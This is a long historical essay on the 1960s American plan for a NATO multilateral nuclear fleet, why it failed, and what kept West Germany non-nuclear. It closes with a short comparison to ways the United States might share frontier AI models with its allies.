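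Some allies also became less willing to take part. In August Luns thought that domestic opposition ruled out Dutch membership for the time being. The Dutch cabinet, Belgium and Britain declined an American invitation to a working group on the fleet, while West Germany, Italy, Greece and Turkey accepted. Britain then moved towards taking part, and the Dutch foreign ministry gave this as its main reason for changing its position. On 22 November 1963, hours before Kennedy's assassination, the Dutch cabinet agreed to join the talks. The foreign ministry had proposed telling the Americans that this did not commit the Netherlands to joining the force.

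### Johnson's green light

Bundy recalled in a 1969 interview for the LBJ Presidential Library that Johnson gave the fleet "a kind of a green light" at a meeting in the spring of 1964. Johnson had received a thorough briefing, so Bundy did not go back to ask whether he meant it. But Bundy said Johnson had not yet worked out where the votes in Congress would come from or what he would have to do to get them.

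The fleet's supporters in the State Department treated the approval as an order. Rusk tried hard to bring in the British and the Dutch, and he asked Luns to explain to Khrushchev that the fleet would not give West Germany control of nuclear weapons. Late in the year Ball told Luns that the United States was determined to go ahead and wanted him to host a conference on the fleet in The Hague in January. Luns suggested New York instead. When a British official made a similar request in mid-December, Luns thought his government could not organise a conference before it had a position on the fleet.

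The British Conservative government had been working on an alternative to the ships. In December 1963 its defence secretary, Peter Thorneycroft, had suggested that the allies put mixed crews on aircraft instead. By June 1964 his ministry had drawn up detailed plans to bring Britain's nuclear-armed V-bombers and new TSR2 strike aircraft under allied control, according to *Mixed Crews*, a press report in New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Papers Past. The government put off any decision on the ships until after the general election that autumn.

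### French pressure on Bonn and The Hague

France had not openly opposed the fleet at the start of 1963, though de Gaulle disliked the Nassau agreement behind it. He saw Nassau as a threat to Western European cohesion, and it was one reason he kept Britain out of the European Economic Community that January. That month he also signed a treaty of friendship with Adenauer, which committed France and West Germany to consult each other on foreign and defence policy. The Bundestag ratified the treaty with a preamble that reaffirmed West Germany's ties to NATO, so the treaty alone did not stop Bonn from joining an American project.

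French opposition became explicit in 1964 as the Americans pressed harder. Bundy thought this made the fleet much less attractive to the Germans, who would now join only if someone pushed them into it. France also had leverage over West Germany outside NATO. The members of the European Economic Community were negotiating a common grain price, and the French and West Germans were far apart. De Gaulle threatened to withdraw from Community business, wreck the Kennedy Round of international trade talks, and leave the Germans with the blame.

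This ultimatum was about grain, but it also affected Dutch views on the missile fleet. On 30 October 1964 Prime Minister Victor Marijnen told his cabinet that creating the fleet would drive the French even further away. By mid-November the Dutch considered it unacceptable to go ahead without France, although Marijnen's predecessor, de Quay, had been ready to isolate France less than two years earlier.

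The Dutch still did not think they could stop the fleet. De Jong, the defence minister and the cabinet's main critic of the plan, said at the October meeting that the French were resigned to the Americans forcing it through.

### Labour's Atlantic Nuclear Force

Wilson's Labour government took office that month. In opposition, Wilson had said what he later called "some hard words" about the fleet and the spread of nuclear weapons. His ministers brought their alternative, the ANF, to Washington in December.

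Britain and the United States would have kept operating their own units in the ANF, and the non-nuclear allies would have provided part of the crews for the rest. According to the State Department's record, Healey offered four Polaris submarines and five or six squadrons of V-bombers with mixed crews. He said this was a third of the force's power, more than anyone had expected Britain to contribute to the MLF. McNamara was willing to consider adding American bombers, but he would not allow mixed crews on Minuteman, the American land-based missile, because the United States was redesigning it and wanted to keep the redesign secret from the Soviet Union.

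The British wanted stricter control of the weapons than the Americans did. At the next session, according to the State Department's record, Healey foresaw at least three vetoes: one for the United States, one for Britain, and one for the non-nuclear members, who would decide among themselves how to use it. He added that Bonn might have its own veto for the sake of equality. He also asked whether the veto should be physical as well as legal, with the weapons locked so that nobody could fire them without a code. Wilson wanted the agreement to say that the American veto would last "now and forever".

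The British also wanted a commander other than SACEUR. They argued that France, as a NATO member, might have a legal right to block a force under SACEUR, and that a separate command would give the Germans equality in another area. Rusk preferred SACEUR but thought lawyers could settle the matter. Britain would keep some bombers out of the force for use elsewhere, partly to deter President Sukarno of Indonesia, which was in conflict with Malaysia.

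Gordon Walker said the two governments agreed that the main purposes were to prevent a Franco-German nuclear alliance and to offer something France might join after de Gaulle. The Wilson Center's study cites a less generous view, that the British proposed the ANF simply to "kill the MLF". *Die dritte Atommacht*, Schrafstetter's (1999) history of British non-proliferation policy, treats that policy as serving Britain's status and its aims towards Germany. The ANF fits this description, because British crews would have kept their own submarines while Germans served only in the mixed units.

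Labour's offer of four Polaris submarines was large on paper, since the Conservatives had been planning for five. But according to *Labour policy and the nuclear inheritance*, a chapter in a history of the British deterrent, the Ministry of Defence was designing a national command system that would let a British government fire its Polaris missiles, or stop anyone else from firing them. Hansard (1964) records that Sir Tufton Beamish, a Conservative MP, asked Wilson how many submarines and bombers he would commit irrevocably, and how the right to withdraw them would differ from Britain's existing right to withdraw forces from NATO. If it did not differ, Britain would have given up very little.

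The British also told the Americans they were unsure whether the Germans wanted surface ships on their merits or because Bonn thought Washington required them. Gordon Walker hoped the Americans would tell Bonn that Washington did not mind which units the force included. Labour may have sincerely preferred its own plan, but it was also looking for a way to remove the ships without refusing them outright.

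### The opposing case that Bundy put to Johnson

Shortly before the British talks, Johnson asked his advisers why Kennedy had been so cautious about the fleet. Bundy replied the next day with a memorandum subtitled "An Alternative View". He told Johnson that his staff had not given him a full and fair account of the case against pressing hard for the fleet, and he wrote one as a devil's advocate. He said he himself favoured "going ahead very hard" with Wilson.

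He began with the demands on Johnson. Some people were talking of sending McNamara to convert the Senate, but Bundy warned that the president would have to do it himself, and that there were better things for him to do. He then went through the opponents:

- De Gaulle's hostility was fixed. A visit to Paris might soften its tone, but the French would accuse the Americans of dividing the alliance until every country had ratified the treaty. The Germans would split under this pressure and partly blame Washington.
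- The Soviet objection was mostly tactical, but it rested on a genuine fear of Germany and appealed to liberals in many countries.
- Most professional soldiers were cool at best. Norstad, whose request for missiles had led to the plan in the first place, was now publicly against it. His successor as SACEUR, Lyman Lemnitzer, was warning that it would divide the alliance. Eisenhower, whose own government had first offered the fleet, might be no better than neutral.
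- The columnist Walter Lippmann and the former diplomat George Kennan were violently opposed. Lippmann believed that nobody wanted the fleet except "a few faddists in the State Department", though Bundy added that on nuclear matters Lippmann saw only what he wished to see.
- The congressional committees on atomic energy and the armed services were wary of any treaty that affected American nuclear power, and warier of changing the law on custody.

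The Senate was the worst obstacle. Hubert Humphrey, a senator and the vice president-elect, said opinion there was strongly opposed on many grounds. Bundy wrote that he knew of "not one hardened supporter" among the senators, and of many sceptics and outright opponents. Merchant had briefed members of Congress informally in 1963, and Humphrey said they had been polite to him but had reacted badly in private. Bundy admitted that the administration had never made a major effort to persuade the senators.

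He also saw a problem with the argument the administration would have to make. Kennedy used to say that the United States would build the fleet only if the Europeans really wanted it. Since many Europeans were sceptical, Johnson would have to tell Congress that the Atlantic alliance needed the fleet to hold together and to keep Germany from "another disastrous national rearmament". The fleet already faced hostility from Americans who feared the Germans, and they would probably not welcome this argument.

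Bundy's devil's advocate argued that Johnson could give up the fleet and still protect most American interests. West Germany would still need the United States, most of the American forces there would stay, and few Germans would choose France over America. Washington could offer more consultation on nuclear matters. This would be an inferior substitute, but a useful sign of goodwill as long as circumstances, and not the Americans, had ended the plan for the fleet. Washington could also leave Britain's Polaris arrangements unsettled to show that it would make no deal that ignored the Germans. If the Cold War heated up, it could return to the plan.

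This left Johnson with two choices. Going "full steam ahead" meant a long political fight, a confrontation with de Gaulle and a possible defeat that would gravely damage the president's prestige. If he went at half steam, there would probably be no fleet, but "it will not be your fault alone". The Germans would cause manageable trouble, and the plan could have a "gradual and ceremonial burial". Johnson would win praise from liberals, soldiers, the British, the French and many Germans.

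Those two descriptions make the first option hard to favor. Bundy may have been giving the other side its due, as he said, but he was a persuasive writer and had held many of these opinions himself in June 1963. By 1969 he remembered telling Johnson that he had "a perfectly clear-cut alternative option", which was to let the plan for the fleet lapse, and he did not mention having recommended the opposite. Historians can fairly cite the memorandum as the best summary of the opposition to the fleet, but not as a record of Bundy's advice.

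### Wilson's visit and Johnson's order

While Johnson and Wilson talked alone on 7 December, their ministers argued about how much support the fleet had. McNamara said he had told von Hassel that the Americans were interested only if the Europeans wanted it, and that the West German government would have to sell it to its own public. Healey asked whether the Americans hadn't been selling the fleet themselves in the past months. When Gordon Walker said he saw no great rush of allies to join, Ball replied that very few things are done by acclamation.

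Johnson did not press Wilson to accept the fleet. *Untitled Read-Out for State Department of Johnson-Wilson Conversation* (Read, 1964) is an account of the first day of their talks, prepared by Benjamin Read, the State Department's executive secretary. According to the Wilson Center's summary of it, Johnson responded positively to the ANF and left it to the British to see whether they could win over Bonn. On 8 December the Americans gave the British written comments on their plan, and the two governments agreed to discuss it with the other allies. Bundy recalled that Johnson was not ready to make the fleet a bargaining issue with Wilson, which he would have had to do to make progress.

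On 17 December Johnson signed National Security Action Memorandum 322, which the White House sent to Rusk and McNamara. He told officials not to press for a binding agreement and wrote that he saw no American reason for even an agreement in principle within the next three months. He did not want anyone to suggest that the United States was eager to act quickly. If other governments wanted a quick agreement for their own reasons, they could work for it, and he did not want the Americans to delay it.

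He also set conditions for any agreement. The United States would accept no deal with Britain that ignored West Germany's legitimate interests, and none with West Germany that ignored those of other European states. It would not sign anything that shut France out, or sign at all before carefully exploring French opinion. Each condition was reasonable, but together they required American officials to satisfy the British, the Germans and to some extent the French without pushing any of them.

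Johnson came close to what Wilson had asked for on the veto. He required any charter to make the force's use of its weapons subject to American consent. He kept the European clause, but the charter could be changed only by a unanimous vote of the members, so Britain could have blocked any move to end the American veto while it remained a member.

Johnson still wanted the plan's original benefits. He said it would take Britain out of strategic deterrence, greatly reduce the danger of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans", and advance collective defence over separate national forces. His claim about Britain was optimistic, given the command system British officials were designing.

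Johnson then made the decision hard to reverse by leaking it. Bundy recalled that Johnson told James Reston of the New York Times the same night, and that the story was on the front page the next morning, before most of the State Department knew. The fleet's supporters thought Bundy was responsible, and he had to tell them that the decision was the president's. Bundy seems to have shortened the timeline, because *N.A.T.O. May Change Nuclear Policy*, a 23 December report in Papers Past, dates the disclosure to the previous day, several days after Johnson signed. By then, American officials were saying that some new nuclear arrangement was possible within six to twelve months, and that there was no deadline.

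### Erhard's last request

The allies approved neither the MLF nor the ANF in 1965. According to the State Department's history of the period, this was partly because France provoked a crisis in the European Economic Community and linked the crisis to its demand for a reorganisation of NATO. Meanwhile McNamara proposed a committee of defence ministers to discuss nuclear planning, which later led to the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), a permanent NATO body.

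When Erhard visited Washington in December 1965, he gave Johnson a paper that again proposed a share in the weapons themselves and suggested that the American, British and West German governments work out the arrangement. Johnson agreed to start talks early in 1966. On 7 March de Gaulle told him that France was taking its forces out of NATO's integrated command and that foreign troops had to leave French soil or come under French command. American officials spent most of that year reorganising the alliance without France.

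Nobody formally cancelled the shared force. In the spring of 1966, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* asked for two versions of proposals on nuclear planning, one of which assumed that the allies would create a "NATO Nuclear Force".

### Would the fleet have been built without each obstacle?

French hostility damaged the project, but the fleet would probably have failed anyway. France had no vote on it, and in early 1963 the Dutch had been willing to go ahead despite French opposition. The French made the Dutch more cautious and gave Strauss and Adenauer an argument against Erhard. If de Gaulle had ignored the fleet, Erhard would have had an easier time at home, but Johnson would still have had no firm supporter of the fleet in the Senate.

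British reluctance mattered more, mainly because it caused delay while other governments watched what Britain would do. The Dutch joined the talks after the British moved towards joining, and in November 1964 Luns told his colleagues that they need not decide anything until the British had negotiated with the Americans and then the Germans. West Germany, Italy, Greece and Turkey had started without Britain, so a fleet was possible without it, but that fleet would not have given the Germans the equality with Britain that Ball was promising them. If Macmillan had agreed to join in the summer of 1963, the allies might have had a draft treaty in 1964, before French opposition hardened, though the treaty would still have had to go to the Senate.

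The effect of easing tension with Moscow is harder to test, because it weakened everyone's reasons for wanting the fleet. Bundy reminded Johnson in December 1964 that the plan dated from 1960–62, when the Soviets were putting heavy pressure on Berlin, and called the absence of that pressure "a major part of our present tactical problem". In 1969 he explained that the officials who first worked on the idea had expected NATO to need new medium-range missiles to balance the Soviet ones, and were looking for the best political way to own weapons that the alliance would buy anyway. After the Cuban missile crisis, Berlin grew calmer, allies fell short of their defence budgets and the military need faded. Supporters then had to argue for the weapon on political grounds alone, which Bundy thought could not work, especially with a nuclear weapon and Congress involved. Schrafstetter notes that by then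 the military leaders of every NATO country considered the force militarily useless.

Détente probably did more harm to the fleet than Britain or France did. If the Soviets had kept up the pressure on Berlin, Congress and the European finance ministries would have had a better reason to pay for the fleet. But another crisis might not have saved it, because frightened allies might have preferred something quicker. In December 1960, with Berlin already under Soviet pressure, NATO's foreign ministers had welcomed Herter's five submarines more warmly than the multilateral force.

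Bundy thought the effort of getting the fleet through Congress finally decided Johnson, who "just didn't think it was worth it". A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents could have defeated it, and the administration also had to change the law on custody. If Congress had been willing, a determined president could probably have had the fleet. Johnson could have pressed Wilson hard, as Bundy advised, and used the unsettled Polaris arrangements as leverage. The smaller allies would then probably have followed, several of them mainly to please him. The Wilson Center's study concludes that political arguments would likely have brought the Dutch into the fleet if the plan had survived, even though their defence minister said he could spare neither men nor money.

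Weak demand among the allies was still the main reason, because it made Congress so hard to persuade. If the Italians, the Dutch, the Belgians and the British had wanted the fleet as much as Erhard did, Merchant could have brought home a draft treaty in 1963. Johnson could then have told the senators that the allies had asked for the fleet and would pay more than half of its cost, which would have been a much easier case to make than that the alliance needed something it had not asked for.

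The West German government wanted a share and asked for it again a year after Johnson's order, but demand was weaker in the rest of the alliance. After newspapers reported that the Americans would no longer press anyone, any group of governments could have taken the lead in 1965. Bundy remembered that the proposal instead disappeared "with astonishing speed for a major diplomatic issue".

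## What kept West Germany non-nuclear after the fleet was dropped

In September 1966, Erhard gave up on a share in the weapons. According to Alberque, he told Johnson that his countrymen no longer counted on it but wanted to know how much say they would get in strategy. He lost office that autumn, and Kurt Georg Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, formed a coalition with the Social Democrats.

West Germany did not start a nuclear weapons programme after the fleet was dropped. Something else may have restrained it, or its leaders may never have wanted a bomb badly enough to need much restraint. Historians and political scientists have pointed to its say in NATO's nuclear planning, American troops and the threat of removing them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a civil nuclear industry that kept the option of a bomb open. All four were present between 1965 and 1975, so their effects are hard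 to separate.

### A seat in the planning group

Officials nicknamed shared ownership the "hardware" solution and consultation the "software" one. McNamara proposed consultation to NATO's defence ministers in Paris at the end of May 1965. Ten of them formed a committee, which first met on 27 November and divided its work among groups on intelligence, communications and nuclear planning. Only the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey sat in the planning group. Its members met in Washington the following February and reviewed the strategic threat, the forces available and the likely outcomes of a nuclear war. In April they planned further work on the targets and purposes of NATO's nuclear strike forces.

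NATO made these arrangements permanent in December 1966. It created a committee on nuclear defence that any member could join, and the Nuclear Planning Group, a smaller body that did the detailed work. West Germany got a permanent seat in the planning group alongside the United States and Britain. Ball had told the British that only mixed crews could put Germans on an equal footing with them. The planning group gave Bonn some of that equality without a shared fleet, although Britain still had its own weapons and West Germany did not.

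A member could learn about the weapons, question the plans and argue for changes, but the group had no power to order or forbid a launch. Bonn wanted more, particularly a right to be consulted before anyone used nuclear weapons from German soil. The State Department's history records that in March 1968 Johnson approved arrangements meant to satisfy German requests for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field". In a letter to Chancellor Kiesinger that September, Johnson set out the chancellor's right to object to selective strikes by German forces.

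Lutsch shows that this right did not cover American forces, so Bonn still had no formal veto over weapons that the United States fired from West German territory or at targets on it. He therefore thinks the common phrase "dual key" is misleading for the West German case. The table compares these arrangements with a fleet under the unanimity rule that Kennedy had wanted.

| What Bonn could do | Shared fleet, unanimity rule | NPG and the 1968 promise |
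|---|---|---|
| Own part of the force | Yes | No |
| Order a launch | No | No |
| Block a launch | All 200 of the fleet's missiles | Selective strikes by German forces |
| Stop American forces from using nuclear weapons on German soil | No | No |

Neither the fleet nor the 1968 promise would have helped West Germany if an American president refused to fire. The fleet offered a stronger veto, but over missiles at sea, which Bonn had less reason to fear than the warheads its own aircraft might have to drop on Germany. A government worried mainly about its own territory might reasonably have preferred the promise.

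There is some evidence that Bonn valued its place in the planning. In January 1967 Schröder, by then defence minister, told the cabinet that the coming treaty must not endanger that place. But Bonn settled for consultation only after it had run out of alternatives. France had left NATO's military structure, Britain had stopped supporting even its own ANF by March 1966, and Washington was looking for a deal with Moscow. West German complaints about unequal treatment also grew louder in the months after NATO created the NPG. The group probably made West Germany's non-nuclear status easier to justify at home, but it cannot explain the country's restraint before 1965, when nothing like it existed.

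### American troops and the threat to remove them

Gerzhoy argues that reassuring an ally may not be enough to stop it from building a bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon it. Scholars have usually assumed that a security guarantee is enough because it makes the bomb unnecessary. In *Article Review 50*, a favourable assessment of Gerzhoy's work, Miller (2016) explains that an ally in a dangerous place can never be fully confident about its protector's future intentions, so it will want nuclear weapons as insurance. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally pursues them and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did. Miller also notes that twelve of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which the usual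 view does not easily explain.

American nuclear weapons stationed in West Germany gave the country highly visible protection. In June 1965 McNamara briefed Chancellor Erhard on these weapons. According to *Nuclear Matters* (1965), an American record of a conversation with Erhard, the chancellor wished he could make the numbers public. George McGhee, the American ambassador, remarked that people often overlooked that Germany was "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". He was counting American weapons, which the Germans could not use without American consent.

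The evidence for explicit threats is thinner. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy told the British he would consider "hauling out" of Europe if Bonn went back on its 1954 pledge. This shows what he was willing to consider, but it could have worked as a threat only if Bonn had heard of it. In February 1968 Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, gave the plainest warning to a West German politician. He told Rainer Barzel, the Christian Democrats' leader in parliament, that if West Germany refused the treaty and armed itself with nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed in the difficult period that followed.

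Schneider and Gerzhoy (2016), in *The United States and West Germany's Quest for Nuclear Weapons*, debated the thesis that American pressure kept West Germany non-nuclear. Rostow's warning is doubtful evidence for it, because Barzel left the warning out of his written summary for Kiesinger and Bonn had already decided against the national bomb Rostow was warning it about. Schneider and Lahti both note that Johnson's government had chosen patience and friendly persuasion over ruthlessness. Kiesinger, the supposed target of the pressure, never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

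When American officials linked troops to German behaviour, it was usually over money. Keeping six divisions in West Germany drained American gold, and Washington wanted Bonn to make up for it by buying American arms. McNamara told his West German counterpart that he was making no threats, but that the United States could not accept the loss without German help. Bonn kept falling behind on its payments. Talks between the Americans, the British and the Germans ended in April 1967 with a compromise that avoided drastic cuts but allowed about 35,000 American military personnel to leave.

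The fear of losing American troops could have stopped a West German bomb even though it did not get Bonn to pay its bills. German officials could haggle over arms purchases because they doubted that the Americans would abandon Europe over a late payment, but a bomb would have given Washington a much better reason to go.

The American threat to withdraw would also have defeated its own purpose if Washington had carried it out. Strauss had said in 1962 that pressure for a German deterrent would become overwhelming only if the Americans seemed to be disengaging, and a withdrawal would have met that condition.

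Miller asks how many troops and what kind of consultation the other half of the bargain requires. On his reading of Gerzhoy's evidence, Johnson's abandonment of the fleet undermined American assurances and led Bonn "again to flirt with nuclear weapons". That would make the fleet an important part of the reassurance, but much depends on what counts as flirting. Erhard asked for another share in nuclear weapons. Alberque recounts that he had already raised the idea in September 1964, before Johnson dropped the fleet. Erhard said, first in private and then in public, that Bonn and Washington would share nuclear weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree on the fleet. Johnson warned him against this.

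Kennedy had predicted this step in a May 1963 letter to Macmillan. He expected a partly secret arrangement with France to follow, and then an independent effort, but there is no good evidence that either happened.

West Germany's general dependence probably did more to restrain it than any single threat. Brandt feared his country would stand alone if it refused the treaty, and his adviser Egon Bahr thought straining relations with West Germany's protector would be even more serious than offending Moscow. Kiesinger conceded in 1969 that West Germany would eventually have to sign, because it could do nothing against a superpower.

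### How the treaty ruled out the fleet

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. American and Soviet negotiators had to word it so that it stopped West Germany from getting control of a weapon without breaking up NATO's existing arrangements.

The American draft of the nonproliferation treaty, from August 1965, kept the earlier wording about "national control", which left room for the fleet. The Soviet draft that September denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny of Johnson's National Security Council staff warned Bundy that the Soviet wording would also prohibit the arrangements under which allies already trained to deliver American warheads. But he thought the Soviets might drop that language if the Americans gave up the fleet.

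The United States and the Soviet Union took a year to make the trade. In New York on 22 September 1966, Rusk proposed to Gromyko that the two countries draft the key articles together, and a small working group did so in about a week. On 24 September Gromyko conceded that the treaty should state what it prohibited, not what it allowed, and should cover warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carried them. The Soviet negotiators then gave up their wording against "participation", "access" to nuclear weapons, training, and placing the weapons on allied territory. In return the Americans accepted a ban on transfers to a group of states.

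Article I of the final treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. Under Article II the other states promise not to receive them. A consortium of NATO members is a recipient, so the United States could not have handed the warheads over to the fleet's joint owners. A joint body could still have owned ships and missiles. Rusk assured Johnson on 15 October that the treaty would not rule out a multilateral entity with non-nuclear members, so long as that entity did not own the warheads. By then nobody was asking for a fleet, but in theory the treaty left room for one like Herter had described in 1960, with its warheads in American custody. It would have blocked the fleet Merchant's team later wanted, which the United States would have controlled only through its vote.

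American officials still had to make sure that Moscow would not publicly reject their reading of the treaty. In April 1967 they gave the Soviets a list of questions from the allies with the American answers. They wrote that the treaty would not prohibit consultation and planning or the deployment of American weapons in allied countries, and that such deployment involved no transfer unless the alliance decided to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". The Soviets took the document without comment and did not contradict it during the negotiations.

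This silence lasted for decades, but in 2015 Russia accused NATO of violating both articles by training non-nuclear allies to use American weapons. Alberque, who worked for NATO at the time but published in a personal capacity, wrote partly to answer that charge. His account of the negotiations relies mainly on American records, which support him on what the two sides knew in 1966.

A narrow form of the European clause survived too. According to the American answers, a federated European state could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France if it controlled all its own defence and foreign policy. No looser European grouping could receive nuclear weapons.

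### Bonn's objections and its signature

Rusk delayed consulting Bonn during these negotiations. *Consultations with the FRG* (Moser 1967), an internal chronology by an official of the American arms-control agency, records that Washington had "stood foursquare" with the West Germans on keeping the option of a fleet under any treaty. On 18 October 1966 Rusk decided not to consult them about the new wording until he was sure that the Soviets were serious. He showed the draft to the West German foreign minister, among others, in December.

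Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, reported that the American embassy did not think "raging" too strong a word for the debate in Bonn that February. Critics said the treaty would hold back civil nuclear research and let inspectors from communist countries spy on West German industry. Hughes thought these objections were sincere but mattered less than the fear that the United States and the Soviet Union had made a deal behind West Germany's back, and many West Germans' refusal to accept a permanent rank below Britain and France.

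The fleet made this resentment worse, because many West Germans were angry that Washington had recently urged them to share in nuclear weapons and was now urging them to renounce the weapons. Wilhelm Grewe, West Germany's ambassador to NATO and one of the treaty's fiercest critics, said that his countrymen had put up with existing inequalities because they hoped these were temporary. He thought the fleet had aimed at long-term equality, whereas the treaty would "institutionalize inequality".

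Some of Bonn's requests show that it was still trying to keep a nuclear option open. On 3 February 1967 the West German ambassador gave the State Department a formal note asking for binding Soviet assurances. One would have preserved the possibility of a nuclear anti-missile system to protect Western Europe, and another would have denied Moscow a veto over how Europe united. This looks like hedging, since the negotiators were protecting a legal exemption and there is no sign that Bonn was preparing to use it. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a background paper for Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral that April, suggests why. It traced Bonn's difficulties to one "unspoken consideration", a reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever without some prospect that Moscow would stop blocking reunification.

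Washington made concessions on smaller points. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* also listed West German suggestions that the Americans had worked into the draft. Euratom would carry out inspections in West Germany, which reduced the fear of communist inspectors, and the treaty would run for 25 years instead of indefinitely.

The coalition still could not agree on the treaty. Kiesinger's cabinet had decided in principle in January 1967 not to oppose it, but Strauss, now finance minister, called it a "super-Yalta" and stayed firmly against it. Hughes nevertheless predicted that the government would sign, because refusing would damage West Germany's moral standing and its attempt to improve relations with Eastern Europe. Kiesinger's government did not sign, but Hughes was apparently right about the motive. After the autumn 1969 election, Brandt formed a government with the small Free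 Democratic Party, without the Christian Democrats, and signed on 28 November. He wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and its allies, which had made signing a test of his sincerity. The Bundestag ratified the treaty in 1975.

West German voters thus contributed more directly to the signature than American pressure did. The Nixon administration put little pressure on Bonn in 1969, which reduced emotional resistance in Germany, according to one of its papers. However, Johnson's officials had spent three years shaping the treaty Brandt signed, and he was well aware that isolation would harm West Germany.

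The NPT went much further than Adenauer's promise of 1954, since it also barred West Germany from receiving a finished weapon or helping to make one abroad. But West Germany had been without a weapons programme for more than a decade when Brandt signed, so the treaty made an existing restraint harder to abandon.

### The option that remained

West Germany was able to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) partly because it kept most of the means to build a bomb later. The National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless" against Moscow* cites a 1966 American intelligence estimate that the country could produce enough nuclear material for a weapon within two years. By 1976 West Germany had seven power reactors in operation and twelve under construction. It could also enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and it had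 agreed to sell such technology to Brazil, which annoyed Washington.

On this view, Bonn never had to choose whether to build a bomb, because it could do without one while the American guarantee held and build one if the guarantee failed. This would explain why German politicians fought so hard over inspections and civil technology, and why they gave way once they had secured acceptable terms.

The industry had an obvious commercial purpose, though, and the same negotiators would have defended it even if nobody in Bonn had ever thought about a bomb. Besides nuclear material, West Germany would have needed a tested or at least reliable design, its own warheads for its missiles, and some way to survive the months in which everyone knew it was building a bomb. British officials who studied the question in 1969 thought a German programme would be technically difficult. The retained capacity probably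 made renunciation easier to accept, but it does not explain why successive governments left it unused.

### Whether the offer bought time

Defenders of the fleet can still argue that the offer helped by keeping the West German government busy during the most dangerous years. Between 1960 and 1965 the Soviets put pressure on Berlin, France tested its first weapons, and Strauss and then von Hassel ran the defence ministry. By the time the offer lapsed, Adenauer had retired, Berlin was calmer and McNamara had a substitute ready.

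Good evidence that the planned fleet held back a German bomb would be a record of West German ministers discussing a step towards a weapon, alone or with France, and postponing it because they expected the fleet. The closest is Strauss telling the Defence Council in December 1961 that a NATO force was the solution. But he also called a national force impossible, which suggests he would have had to do without a German bomb even if nobody had offered a fleet.

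A burst of West German nuclear activity after Johnson's order of December 1964 would also count as evidence. Examples would be approaches to Paris, purchases of nuclear material outside inspection, or new weapons studies in the defence ministry. So far, historians have instead found Erhard's request for another shared force, followed by hard bargaining over the treaty.

The timing of earlier events also gives little evidence that the offer kept West Germany non-nuclear. West Germany came closest to a weapon in its talks with France and Italy in 1957–58, before anyone had proposed a fleet. There is no sign of a German programme in the two and a half years between the end of those talks and Herter's proposal, or in the years after Johnson dropped the fleet.

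The offer may still have helped Erhard answer his critics, and a few more years without a German bomb were worth having. But Washington held back from a treaty with Moscow to protect the fleet, encouraged Bonn to expect a share in nuclear weapons, and then had to deal with the anger when it withdrew that prospect. On the available evidence, West Germany's dependence and its leaders' caution would have kept it non-nuclear for almost as long without the offer.

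### Strauss's condition in 2025 and 2026

Strauss's claim about American disengagement has become easier to test since 2025, as more Europeans have come to doubt that the United States would defend them. In February 2025 Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor that May, said that Germany should talk to Britain and France about whether their nuclear protection could extend to it. His proposal was close to what the German Gaullists had wanted in 1964. President Emmanuel Macron replied in March that he would open a debate on the subject, but he insisted that only the French president could decide to use French weapons, which would give France a veto as their owner.

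On 29 January, the German broadcaster n-tv reported new calls for Germany to have tactical nuclear weapons to deter Russia (Payne 2026). Four days later, it reported that a majority of Germans opposed having nuclear weapons of their own. Payne doubts that the renewed interest will lead Germany to leave the NPT and build a bomb under present conditions, but adds that Europe's security situation is changing quickly.

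Lutsch recalls that in 2009 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted the last American nuclear weapons out of Germany, without requiring Russia to reduce its own. By early 2026 some Germans were publicly arguing for nuclear weapons that no West German government of the 1960s had openly requested. Strauss seems to have been right that doubts about American protection create pressure for a German deterrent.

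It is much less clear that he was right to call the pressure overwhelming. His condition is only partly met, because people doubt the United States but it has not left. Germany also faces legal obstacles that did not exist in his time. It would have to leave the NPT, and in the 1990 treaty that opened the way to reunification it again renounced the manufacture, possession and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming chancellor's first response was to ask two allies for protection, and most Germans did not want a national bomb. West German leaders similarly asked in the 1960s for a share in someone else's weapons before they considered making their own.

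## Proposals to give allies a share in frontier AI

Private companies, the leading ones mostly American, own frontier AI models and sell access to them around the world. A German company today can buy the use of an American model, whereas West Germany could not rent an American missile in 1963. Allied governments therefore start as customers, and they now have to decide whether that is enough.

Some writers want the United States to start a joint project with its allies, or to offer them benefits if they regulate AI strictly. Others want the allies to build a model without the United States, or to bargain for better terms as customers. Who could cut off an ally's access depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

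### Four ways to share a model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Serving many users takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and training a successor takes far more chips. But anyone with a readable copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

The most limited form of sharing is paid access over a network. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the ally sends requests and receives answers. The developer can record requests, refuse some of them, slow the service down, substitute a different version or close the account. It can do all this without the cooperation of anyone in the ally's country, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that in June 2026 an American export-control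 directive led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

A developer can also run a copy of its model in a data centre in the ally's country while keeping control of the copy. The ally's requests then need not leave the country, which matters for medical or military data. To stop the host from copying the weights, the developer can encrypt them and release the key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. If the developer stops releasing keys, the copy becomes useless at the next restart. A host government that seized the machines would get a file it couldn't read, although it would then have time to look for a way around the protections.

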